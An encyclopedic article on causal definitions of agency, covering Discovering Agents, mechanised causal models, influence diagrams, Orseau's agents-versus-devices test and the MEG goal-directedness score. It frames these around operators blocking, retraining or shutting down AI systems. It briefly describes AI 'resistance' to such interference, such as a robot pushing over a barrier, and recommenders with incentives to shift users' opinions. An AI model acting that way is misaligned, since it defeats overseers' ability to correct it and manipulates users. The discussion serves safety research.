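# Causal definitions of agency and human interference with AI systems

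## Interventions, policies and purposive behaviour

Causal definitions of agency are formal proposals for distinguishing agents from other systems by how they would behave under different conditions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first, which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

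Causal definitions of agency interest AI safety researchers partly because operators can interfere with AI systems by blocking an action, rewriting the objective or switching the system off. Such interference changes what the system's actions lead to, and an agent in the causal sense responds to changes of this kind. Adaptation is any change of policy in response to a lasting change in how things work. Resistance is adaptation that makes human interference less likely or less effective. If an operator puts a barrier in a warehouse robot's way, learning to drive around it is adaptation, while learning to push it over is also resistance.

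Causal modelling and decision theory provide the tools to state all this exactly, but the central idea is older and goes back to work in the 1940s on purpose in animals and machines.

### Observing and intervening

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with three variables. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency (K = 1), though she cannot tell when. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work (B = 1) and to give her a migraine (M = 1). Eating a banana has no effect on whether she gets a migraine.

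The deficiency is present on one day in five. B takes the same value as K nine times in ten and the opposite value otherwise, and M does the same with its own independent element of chance. These chance elements are exogenous variables, set outside the model. The model's graph has an arrow from K to B and another from K to M, but no arrow between B and M.

Seeing Cheryl eat a banana is evidence that she has a potassium deficiency. She eats one on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and she has the deficiency on 18 of every 26 of those days. For someone who sees her eat one, the probability of a deficiency therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.69, and the probability of a migraine rises to about 0.65.

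Suppose instead that a colleague makes Cheryl eat a banana. Whether she eats it now depends on the colleague, so her eating it is not evidence about her potassium, and the probability of a migraine stays at 0.26, the same as on a random day. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. Pr(M = 1 | B = 1) is the probability of a migraine given that someone observes Cheryl eating a banana, and Pr(M = 1 | do(B = 1)) is the probability given that someone makes her eat one. To compute the latter, we replace the equation for B with B = 1, which removes the arrow into B from the graph, then leave the other equations unchanged and solve the model again.

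A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Cheryl gains one unit of utility from a banana (b) and loses twenty from a migraine (m), so her utility is b − 20m.

| | Chance of migraine | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| An observer sees her eat a banana | 0.65 | −12 |
| An observer sees her go without | 0.12 | −2.4 |
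| An intervention makes her eat one | 0.26 | −4.2 |
| An intervention makes her go without | 0.26 | −5.2 |

Cheryl should leave the banana alone if she goes by the observed correlations, but she should eat it and enjoy the free unit if she goes by what eating it would cause. Causal decision theory recommends the second calculation, in which she treats her own action as an intervention. Philosophers still debate whether the two approaches differ, because if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she will no longer believe in the arrow from K to B, and both calculations will give the same answer. The formal work on agency takes the causal reading and evaluates an action by its effects.

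### Policies and influence diagrams

An ordinary causal model has an equation for every endogenous variable, but a decision problem lacks an equation for at least one. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), a decision variable has no function until an agent selects one, and that function is the agent's policy.

Decision problems are usually drawn as influence diagrams, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) traces to Howard and Matheson in 1984. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance variables, which the environment determines, and diamonds for outcomes that carry utility. A solid arrow shows causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a square shows information the decision-maker has when it chooses. In the one-step diagram in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a dotted arrow runs from the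 starting state to the action, solid arrows run from both of these to the next state, and a final arrow runs from the next state to the reward.

A policy π(d | pa) gives the probability of each action d for every possible observation pa. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes that specifying a policy turns the decision into an ordinary variable and the whole diagram into an ordinary causal model. One can then compute the expected utility of each policy and pick the best.

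*Discovering Agents* uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (the decision, D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position, X, matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is otherwise the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility, U, of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not. Going right therefore has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while going left has an expected utility of 0.30.

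### Setting a value and changing a rule

After many trials, the mouse reliably goes right. On one trial, an experimenter picks it up and puts it in the left square, regardless of its choice. This is an object-level intervention because it fixes the value of X on one occasion, after the mouse has settled on its policy. The chance of cheese on that trial falls to 0.1. The mouse's policy does not change, because the mouse had no warning and learns only from earlier trials.

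The experimenter could instead tilt the floor permanently, so that the mouse now slides the wrong way three times out of four. X still depends on D, but by a different rule. A variable's mechanism is the rule by which it depends on its direct causes, and for a decision this rule is the policy. Changing a mechanism before the policy has settled is a mechanism intervention. The expected value of going right is now 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and that of going left is 0.70. A mouse with enough trials to learn this will switch to going left.

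The literature also uses the terms "pre-policy" and "post-policy" interventions, which rightly emphasise timing. Kenton and colleagues describe the decision-maker as aware of a pre-policy change and unaware of a post-policy one, but here a system can count as aware if the change simply lasts long enough to shape what it learns.

An experimenter who intervened only on single trials would see no difference between the mouse and a clockwork toy that always rolls to the right. Only a lasting change in the rules can reveal the difference. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each mechanism its own node in what they call a mechanised causal model.

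Influence diagrams cannot do this alone, because whoever draws one has already decided which variables to mark with a square, as decisions. The same researchers complain that modellers often just assume the answer. People have long asked what justifies treating a variable as a decision.

### Purpose in cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms, began with an attempt to restore purpose as a scientific concept. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made this attempt in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which grew out of wartime work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

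"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, and admits that this definition is vague. Its examples are clearer. A clock runs in an orderly way but not toward any final state. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but nothing in the gun ties it to a target, and its owner can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target steer it. This is called negative feedback, where the gap between the object and its goal controls what the object does next, so if the ship turns, the torpedo turns too. A striking snake moves too fast for signals from the frog to correct the strike midway. A frog that jumps during the strike is much like the experimenter who moves the mouse once, since neither the strike nor the policy can change in time.

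Rosenblueth and his co-authors defined purposefulness as "quite independent of causality" because teleology had been discredited for seeming to place a cause after its effect. The later definitions do rely on causality, but they don't require backward causation. The mouse's policy is shaped by how cheese generally comes about, which it has learned from earlier trials, and not by the particular piece of cheese at the end of today's run.

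Feedback is also rather easy to find, even in simple systems. In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) pointed out that a pendulum pushed to the right develops a force to the left, and vice versa, so a medieval observer could have said that it seeks the centre. Any stable system corrects deviations in this sense. Ashby asked what else a brain does, and his answer comes close to the modern definition.

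An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by working the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings. If someone connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot will respond to the next small disturbance by increasing the roll, and will keep increasing it, because its rule works only with the original connection. Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, that could change its rule. Each of its four units had a magnet whose movements affected the other units through electrical connections, and a stepping switch that could set those connections to any of 25 randomly chosen values, giving 390,625 combinations in all. When a magnet swung too far from the centre (about 45 degrees), its switch stepped to a new value and kept stepping until the magnet came back.

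In one test Ashby ran a single unit and reversed its wiring by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved once, and the first new value happened to work. When he reversed the wiring again, three values failed before the fourth brought the magnet to rest. He saw the same pattern in surgery on animals. After the neurobiologist Roger Sperry crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm, the animal was badly uncoordinated at first but recovered until it moved almost normally. Ashby argued that, for the cortex, crossing the nerves is no different from rebuilding a food box so that the monkey must push a lever it used to pull. In each case the system's usual output began to have a different effect, and the system changed to an output that worked.

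Unlike the mouse, the homeostat changes its settings only after it runs into trouble. It then searches blindly and keeps the first setting that ends the trouble, without comparing expected utilities. Ashby's work supplies the test of changed conditions, but no account of what the system aims for beyond staying within limits.

### The intentional stance and the rock

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency from the observer's point of view. In Kenton and colleagues' summary of his intentional stance, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can usefully understand as an attempt to optimise some objective. They also take from Dennett the idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it acts because it expects the action to lead to something it wants.

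A loose reading of the stance counts too many things as agents. Their counterexample is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a certain pipe. If the objective is to reduce the flow of water, an observer who looked only at results would have to rate the rock a perfect optimiser. But if the pipe were widened, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit behaves differently. It chose the price for its effect on profit, so if its customers become more sensitive to price and the firm learns of this, it will probably change the price.

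Kenton and colleagues also use the rock example to criticise a more technical definition, proposed by Orseau and others in 2018, under which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by reference to an objective. They object that this definition considers only what a system actually does, so the rock may qualify. The definition is also of little use in very simple settings, since a choice between left and right is already too short to describe more briefly. A test based on changed conditions works in both cases. It also doesn't require a system to perform well, so a clumsy mouse that mostly misses the cheese can pass, provided that its policy changes when the ice or the cheese moves.

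### Three forms of human interference

People interfere with AI systems in three main ways. They block an action, so that it has no effect or something else happens instead. They modify the system's policy or objective, for example by retraining it. Or they shut the system down, after which it does nothing. Any of these can happen once and without warning, or regularly throughout the system's training.

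The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system under study and has "no essential connection with human action". Ashby viewed his own interference with his homeostat in the same way. He once joined two of its magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together, a complication nobody had thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable and stepped through new settings until it found one that worked. This setting relied on the fibre so heavily that the machine became unstable again when he removed it. In another trial he acted as a trainer, forcing one magnet to an extreme position whenever two others moved in the same direction. After two such punishments, the pair moved in opposite directions. Ashby remarked that an apparatus following the same rule could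 have taken his place.

An overseer of an AI system may be harder to replace with an apparatus. A person may block actions because of what the system has done, and the system may be able to influence that person, whereas ice does not become slippery in response to what the mouse does. Modification raises a different difficulty because it changes the policy itself, not the conditions the policy responds to. A system cannot adapt after it has been shut down, so any adaptation to shutdown has to come beforehand, through training or foresight. It is therefore an open question whether blocking, modifying and shutting down are each just another changed condition, like a tilted floor or a wider pipe, and whether a system that adapts to them must also resist them.

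## Agents as systems that would change their policy

The informal definition in *Discovering Agents* does not specify which changed conditions count, or how to tell that a system changed its policy for the sake of an outcome. Kenton and colleagues address both gaps with a procedure. An experimenter changes a system's rules one at a time, records which other rules change in response, and draws the results as a graph. A labelling step then identifies decisions and goals from the graph. Under the formal definition, a system contains an agent if this procedure finds a decision in it.

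### Rules that respond to other rules

A mechanised causal model pairs each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, with a second variable whose value is the mechanism of the first. Kenton and colleagues, who call the ordinary variables object-level, took the construction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which they drew on before its publication. That work deals with games in which several players choose policies, so the modeller already knows which variables to label as decisions. Kenton and colleagues removed these labels because they want to find out which variables are decisions.

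Much causal modelling assumes that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For example, the physical law by which air temperature depends on altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent's policy violates this assumption. When the ice changes, the mouse's policy changes too, so the graph needs an arrow from the mechanism that determines the mouse's position to the mouse's policy. This arrow runs against the order of events in any single trial, where the mouse chooses and then slides. Unlike arrows between object-level variables, mechanism arrows can also form a loop, as when two competing firms each adjust to the other's pricing policy.

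To measure a mechanism, an experimenter has to watch many trials after the learning has settled. Complete precision would take infinitely many.

### Telling ends from means

The mouse responds to changes in the ice and in where the cheese tends to be, but it has no interest in the ice itself. To distinguish a system's goals from what it merely uses, the experimenter has to break connections between variables and see which responses remain.

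A structural mechanism intervention does this. It replaces a variable's mechanism with one that ignores the variable's object-level causes. In symbols, an intervention ṽ on the mechanism Ṽ of a variable V is structural if

Pr(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

The variable may still take different values, but its parents no longer affect them. For example, if the ice were so slippery that the mouse landed left or right with equal chance whatever it chose, its position would not depend on its choice. Because the experimenter's change to the mechanism is lasting, the mouse can learn that its choice no longer affects where it lands.

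Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism can still respond to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut off from W everything that W directly affects.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism once the experimenter has cut off from V everything that V directly affects.

The first condition identifies what the system values for its own sake. If W mattered only as a means to something later, the system would stop valuing W once W no longer led to it. The second condition requires that V responds because of V's effects.

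For the mouse, all of this comes down to one formula. Let p be the probability that the mouse goes where it chooses, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left finds it with probability (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The mouse should go right when this is positive and left when it is negative.

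| p (goes where it chooses) | q (cheese on the right) | Value of going right | Value of going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

Reversing either p or q alone flips the best choice, so the graph gets arrows to the policy from the mechanisms of both the position (p) and the cheese (q). Reversing both leaves the mouse going right. An experimenter who only changed the two together would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the mouse's policy doesn't depend on either mechanism, so the method varies one mechanism while holding the others fixed.

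The last two rows of the table show the cuts. Setting q to 0.5 makes finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The experimenter can then make the ice as slippery as they like, and the mouse has no reason to change its choice. The arrow from the position's mechanism therefore fails the first condition, so being on the right is only a means to the cheese.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism meets both conditions, so it is terminal. Nothing in the model comes after finding the cheese, so there are no effects to cut and the policy still responds to q. Setting p to 0.5 then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. Moving the cheese no longer gives the mouse a reason to prefer either side, so the response disappears, as the second condition requires.

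The second condition matters more in systems where some rules change without a decision. Suppose a company trains a program on past user data to predict how often people will click on a website's recommendations. If people begin to react differently to them, the retrained program will make different predictions. The mechanism of the predicted clicks has responded to the mechanism of human opinion. But predicted clicks affect nothing further in the model, so the response cannot be for the sake of a later effect. The arrow between the two mechanisms therefore fails the second condition, and the method correctly does not classify the prediction as a decision.

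### From experiments to a diagram

The mouse's world has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables. The discovery algorithm tests all 30 ordered pairs of these six variables. For each pair, it holds the other four variables fixed by intervention, changes the first variable and checks whether the second responds. It draws an arrow from the first to the second if at least one combination of settings produces a response.

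This yields seven arrows for the mouse. Two join the object-level variables, from choice to position and from position to cheese. Three each run from a mechanism to its own variable, and the other two are the arrows into the policy. The algorithm then checks the graph's form and stops with an error if any object-level variable lacks a mechanism, has more than one, or influences a mechanism. Otherwise it applies the two conditions above to each arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

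The labelling step labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves it, and chance otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the mouse, this recovers the original influence diagram, with the choice as a decision, the position as chance and the cheese as a utility. In a plain chain of causes where no mechanism responds to any other, the method finds no decisions and therefore no agents.

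Running the procedure on a large system would take many experiments. In a discussion under an online summary of the work by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But the algorithm as written must try every combination of settings for the remaining variables to rule out an arrow between two variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The procedure is most likely to be useful in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

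### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method works under five assumptions. Suppose a real system is a game with a true influence diagram. The discovery algorithm followed by the labelling step will then recover that diagram exactly, with every arrow and decision in place and every utility assigned to the right agent. The assumptions are these:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one utility in it. Two variables connect in this sense when the decision can influence the utility without going through another of the agent's utilities. This lets the method count agents and gives every decision something to respond to.
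2. Every agent responds optimally to any set of mechanism changes, in every situation it might face. A policy will then change whenever there is a good enough reason to change it.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, which excludes changes without a reason. With p at 0.5, a mouse that picked sides at whim might happen to switch just as the cheese moved.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. This stops the method from labelling anything else as a decision.
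5. The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule relating it to its direct causes. Without this power, some of the necessary tests would be impossible.

The proof constructs an experiment for each decision. Suppose an agent makes a decision D, with values 0 and 1, that can influence one of its utilities, U. The experimenter makes each variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it, and makes everything else ignore D. U then equals 1 exactly when D does, so an optimal agent chooses 1. Next, the experimenter reverses U's rule, so that U equals 1 when D equals 0, and the agent switches to 0. The experimenter has also cut U off from everything it normally affects, so the agent must have switched because of U itself. Finally, the experimenter cuts D off from everything it affects. All policies are then equally good, so an agent with a fixed way of breaking ties keeps the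 same policy however U's rule changes. The arrow from U's mechanism to the policy therefore meets both conditions.

A similar argument shows that only utilities have outgoing terminal arrows. If a variable is not a utility, and the experimenter has cut off everything it affects, changing its mechanism cannot alter anyone's expected utility, so no optimal agent would respond to the change.

The matching claim for decisions is much less of a discovery. The method never mislabels a chance variable as a decision because, under the fourth assumption, no chance variable has an incoming terminal arrow. If some natural process adjusted one mechanism in a way that met both conditions, the method would report an agent. The theorem gives no reason to think that all such adjustment is agency.

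The method can still find decisions when some of the assumptions fail, though it may also report false ones. The model has to include the utility, or at least a variable on a causal path to it, and that variable has to matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter also needs a change that makes a different policy optimal, and has to make it in a way the policy can respond to.

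Kenton and colleagues think the first assumption is the most likely to exclude interesting cases. When two agents share a utility, like a robot and the person it assists, the method identifies only one agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's action affects only Bob's payoff, while Bob's action affects Ann's. Ann could gain by adopting a policy that leads Bob to treat her better. But no path runs from her action to her own payoff, so the method classifies her choice as a chance variable. The assumption of optimal response also prevents Ann from exploiting her policy's effect on Bob, although a real person in her position might well do so.

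### Learning of the change

All the tests require the system to find out that its circumstances have changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and makes this requirement explicit, describing agents as systems that would adapt "if they were aware" that their decisions influenced the world differently. An experimenter can tell a person about the change, but a mouse needs repeated trials to discover it. Some players in a game may know about a change that is unknown to others, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the formal treatment to cases where each agent responds only to the interventions visible to it.

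A system that fails to respond might therefore not be an agent, or it might not have had the chance to learn, or the change may have been too small to make a different policy better. If the ice gets worse and p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the mouse still finds the cheese 58% of the time by going right and 42% by going left, so even a mouse that knows about the change will keep going right. A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one because the experimenter has seen the policy respond.

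An agent needs considerable knowledge to respond well to many different changes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem about agents that are told of each change and respond almost optimally. An observer could use these agents' responses alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters to them. The theorem does not establish whether or how the agents store such a model.

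Real learners rarely respond optimally. A mouse that responds imperfectly can still pass the test, but the theorem in *Discovering Agents* no longer guarantees that the method will draw the right diagram. Some of the same researchers acknowledge this limit in a later, informal account, *Agency from a Causal Perspective*. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write there that a mechanism that adapts to another "may" belong to a decision, and that the criteria are necessary and sufficient only for ideal game-theoretic players.

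### Correcting a wrong diagram

Safety researchers use influence diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to control, so a mistake in the diagram can make the system look safer than it is. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward each will bring.

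In a one-step version, the critic produces a list Q with an estimated reward for every action. The actor chooses an action A, which leads to a state S, and the state determines the reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one natural way to diagram this system is misleading. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as chance. Neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to the critic's utility. The usual rules for reading incentives off a diagram therefore imply that the system is not trying to influence either of them. In practice it clearly is, since such a system is trained to get reward. Christiano took the example as a reason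 to doubt this kind of analysis in general.

Applying the discovery algorithm shows that the error is in the diagram. Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 0. The critic has learned this, and the actor goes left. An experimenter then swaps the results of the two actions. If the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor keeps going left, because its utility depends only on those estimates. Once the critic has relearned the value of both actions, the actor goes right. There is therefore an arrow from the mechanism of the state to the critic's policy and another from the critic's policy to the actor's policy, but none directly from the mechanism of the state to the actor's policy.

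The actor's policy also has an incoming terminal arrow, from the mechanism of Y. The labelling step therefore marks the actor's choice as a decision with utility Y, and the critic's estimates as a decision with utility W. The correct diagram has two agents, and the rules that gave the falsely reassuring result apply only to diagrams with one. No other result replaces it, and Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new concept of incentive to capture what the actor and critic jointly try to influence.

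Kenton and colleagues also offer a simpler diagram in which a single agent chooses A to obtain R. This diagram shows the expected incentives to influence the state and the reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, object that Kenton and colleagues never argued for it. An argument is needed because neither the actor nor the critic aims at the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one, to show that the single-agent diagram is a valid abstraction of the two-agent diagram. The actor and critic together therefore act as one agent that maximises reward.

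A second correction concerns a recommender design that *Agent Incentives* had judged safe. That paper shares an author, Tom Everitt, with *Discovering Agents*. Content recommenders may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. The proposed remedy was to score the recommender on clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of on actual clicks. In the influence diagram, no path runs from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the score, so the paper concluded that the recommender had no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

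If engineers train the click predictor on past user data, as they commonly do, its predictions will reflect how earlier users changed after seeing recommendations. There is then an arrow from the mechanism of opinion change to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another from there to the recommender's policy. A recommender whose policy depends on how its recommendations change people could reasonably be described as trying to change them. A different way of computing the predictions would avoid this problem, but the influence diagram is the same in both cases.

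Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an incentive analysis based on the diagram alone only if no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows. Their algorithm for turning an influence diagram back into a mechanised graph also misses the arrow into the click predictor, because the diagram does not record it.

### Agents and devices

The causal test requires experiments, whereas *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tries to identify agents by observation alone. It calls a system a device if a mapping from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal describes it best. The observer gives each possibility a prior probability of one half, then updates on the system's behaviour using Bayes' rule. In the most general version, a device that takes n bits to describe gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

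Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone directly, whereas someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is easier to describe by its goal. "It wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat falls in between, because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", and the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple.

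Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They described the triangle either as a device or as an agent. A device could react only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 10¹⁴ possible sets of reactions. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each description, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

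| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probable) |

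On the direct path to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle also counts as an agent on the inefficient path to the blue balloon, because a device would have been unlikely to reach it at all. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. A single fixed goal explained this path worse than a device did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but a goal that could change explained it much better (30.3). Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends on which goals the observer considers.

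Kenton and colleagues object that the approach would count the lucky rock as an agent and that it has little evidence to use in very simple settings. Both problems arise because the approach relies on what the system actually does. The triangle's direct path raises the same doubt, since a toy built to make exactly those moves would have taken the same path. Moving the balloon and giving the triangle time to learn would distinguish the two.

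Under the causal test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it does not adapt. Levine points out that if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of the heater, it will respond to cold by making the room colder. Contrary to what Orseau and colleagues suggest, the Go network is not an agent under this test either, because it will not adapt once its training has ended, although the training process that produced it would.

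Observation still has practical advantages. Often only a recording is available, and few people would let an experimenter change the rules of a working system to classify it. The method of Orseau and colleagues also gives a probability, while the causal test gives a yes or no.

Any goal-based definition of agency has to deal with trivial goals. Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function. They note that everything then qualifies, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has the same utility. They therefore require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms, so a rock that stays the same size in every pipe is an agent only in the trivial sense. The terminal arrows in *Discovering Agents* exclude the rock without an added requirement.

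### Dividing up a physical system

The procedure starts from a list of variables that someone has already divided into mechanisms and object-level variables, but physical systems do not come with such a list. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised this objection in the discussion under the online summary by Kenton and colleagues. He wrote that the definition works well once the variables are neatly divided, but that applying it to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy. It also requires knowing which of the policy's causes represent the influence of its actions, since an action cannot literally change the policy that already produced it.

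Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have right answers, and thought the definition did more to "crystallise how hard it is to identify agents" than to show how to identify them. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list the need to label mechanisms by hand as one difference between their measure and *Discovering Agents*. Matt MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.

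Everitt agreed with Carey that the formalism relies on the division, but replied that repeated interaction supplies a natural one. He referred to an appendix that derives it for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a two-round example, each round has a choice and a reward. The policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one, because the program learns from them. The reward in round one depends on the rule that sets the payoffs, so that rule influences the later policy through an ordinary event, the first reward.

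The derivation then leaves the first round's choice and reward out of the model, so the round-one payoff rule's indirect influence on the round-two policy becomes a direct arrow. Next it merges the mechanisms of the two rounds. Observing the merged policy means observing the round-two policy, after learning, while intervening on a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds. The resulting mechanised graph has a terminal arrow from the payoff rule to the policy, and the labelling step identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as its utility.

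The derivation also resolves Carey's point about actions reaching back, because the arrow from payoff to policy represents many earlier rounds in which the program acted, got a reward and adjusted its policy. A mechanism is anything that stays fixed within a round, as opposed to an object-level variable, which takes a new value each round.

This answer works well for systems that have rounds, including most reinforcement learning in simulation. Somebody still has to decide where each round begins and ends, and the policy must not change during a round. A person who notices something odd halfway through a task may change their policy immediately. An object-level event would then influence a mechanism, and the discovery algorithm would stop with an error. Systems that act only once have no earlier rounds to leave out.

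Everitt answered the spinal reflex and ant examples differently, by appealing to evolution. Evolution would have given people other reflexes in other surroundings, so he traced a reflex back to an "agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat's agency comes from its designers. This extends the definition to cover these cases, but it also implies that there is agency in the history of almost anything that evolution or an engineer has shaped.

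Everitt also said that the value of the work lies in clarifying how concepts such as agency and incentive relate to each other, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant" to that value. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the abstract of the journal version, which is more cautious than the original. It says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the choice of variables alone can determine whether a causal model contains an agent.

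## Degrees of goal-directedness and dependence on description

The test in *Discovering Agents* does not distinguish a skilful agent from a clumsy one. Later proposals replace its yes-or-no answer with a score, or state what that answer is relative to.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how well a goal predicts what the system does. In their example, a mouse is again in the middle of three squares, but there is no ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see it before moving. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

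A goal alone predicts little, because the mouse may be good or bad at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility the mouse could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Such a policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

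π\*(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the mouse sees, d is its move, and the sum runs over all the moves d′ it could make. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better moves. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, at a high β it nearly always approaches the cheese, and at a negative β it tends to avoid it.

The score compares the best of these predictions with a random guess:

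MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ].

E is the average over what the system does under its policy π. The sum is over its decisions D, each with n options and observations Pa, and the maximum is over the policies π\*. Logarithms are natural.

Suppose the mouse approaches the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 for approaching. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always approaches is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

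| How often the mouse approaches the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last two rows may look odd, since a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards it. This happens because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for systems that do worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity.

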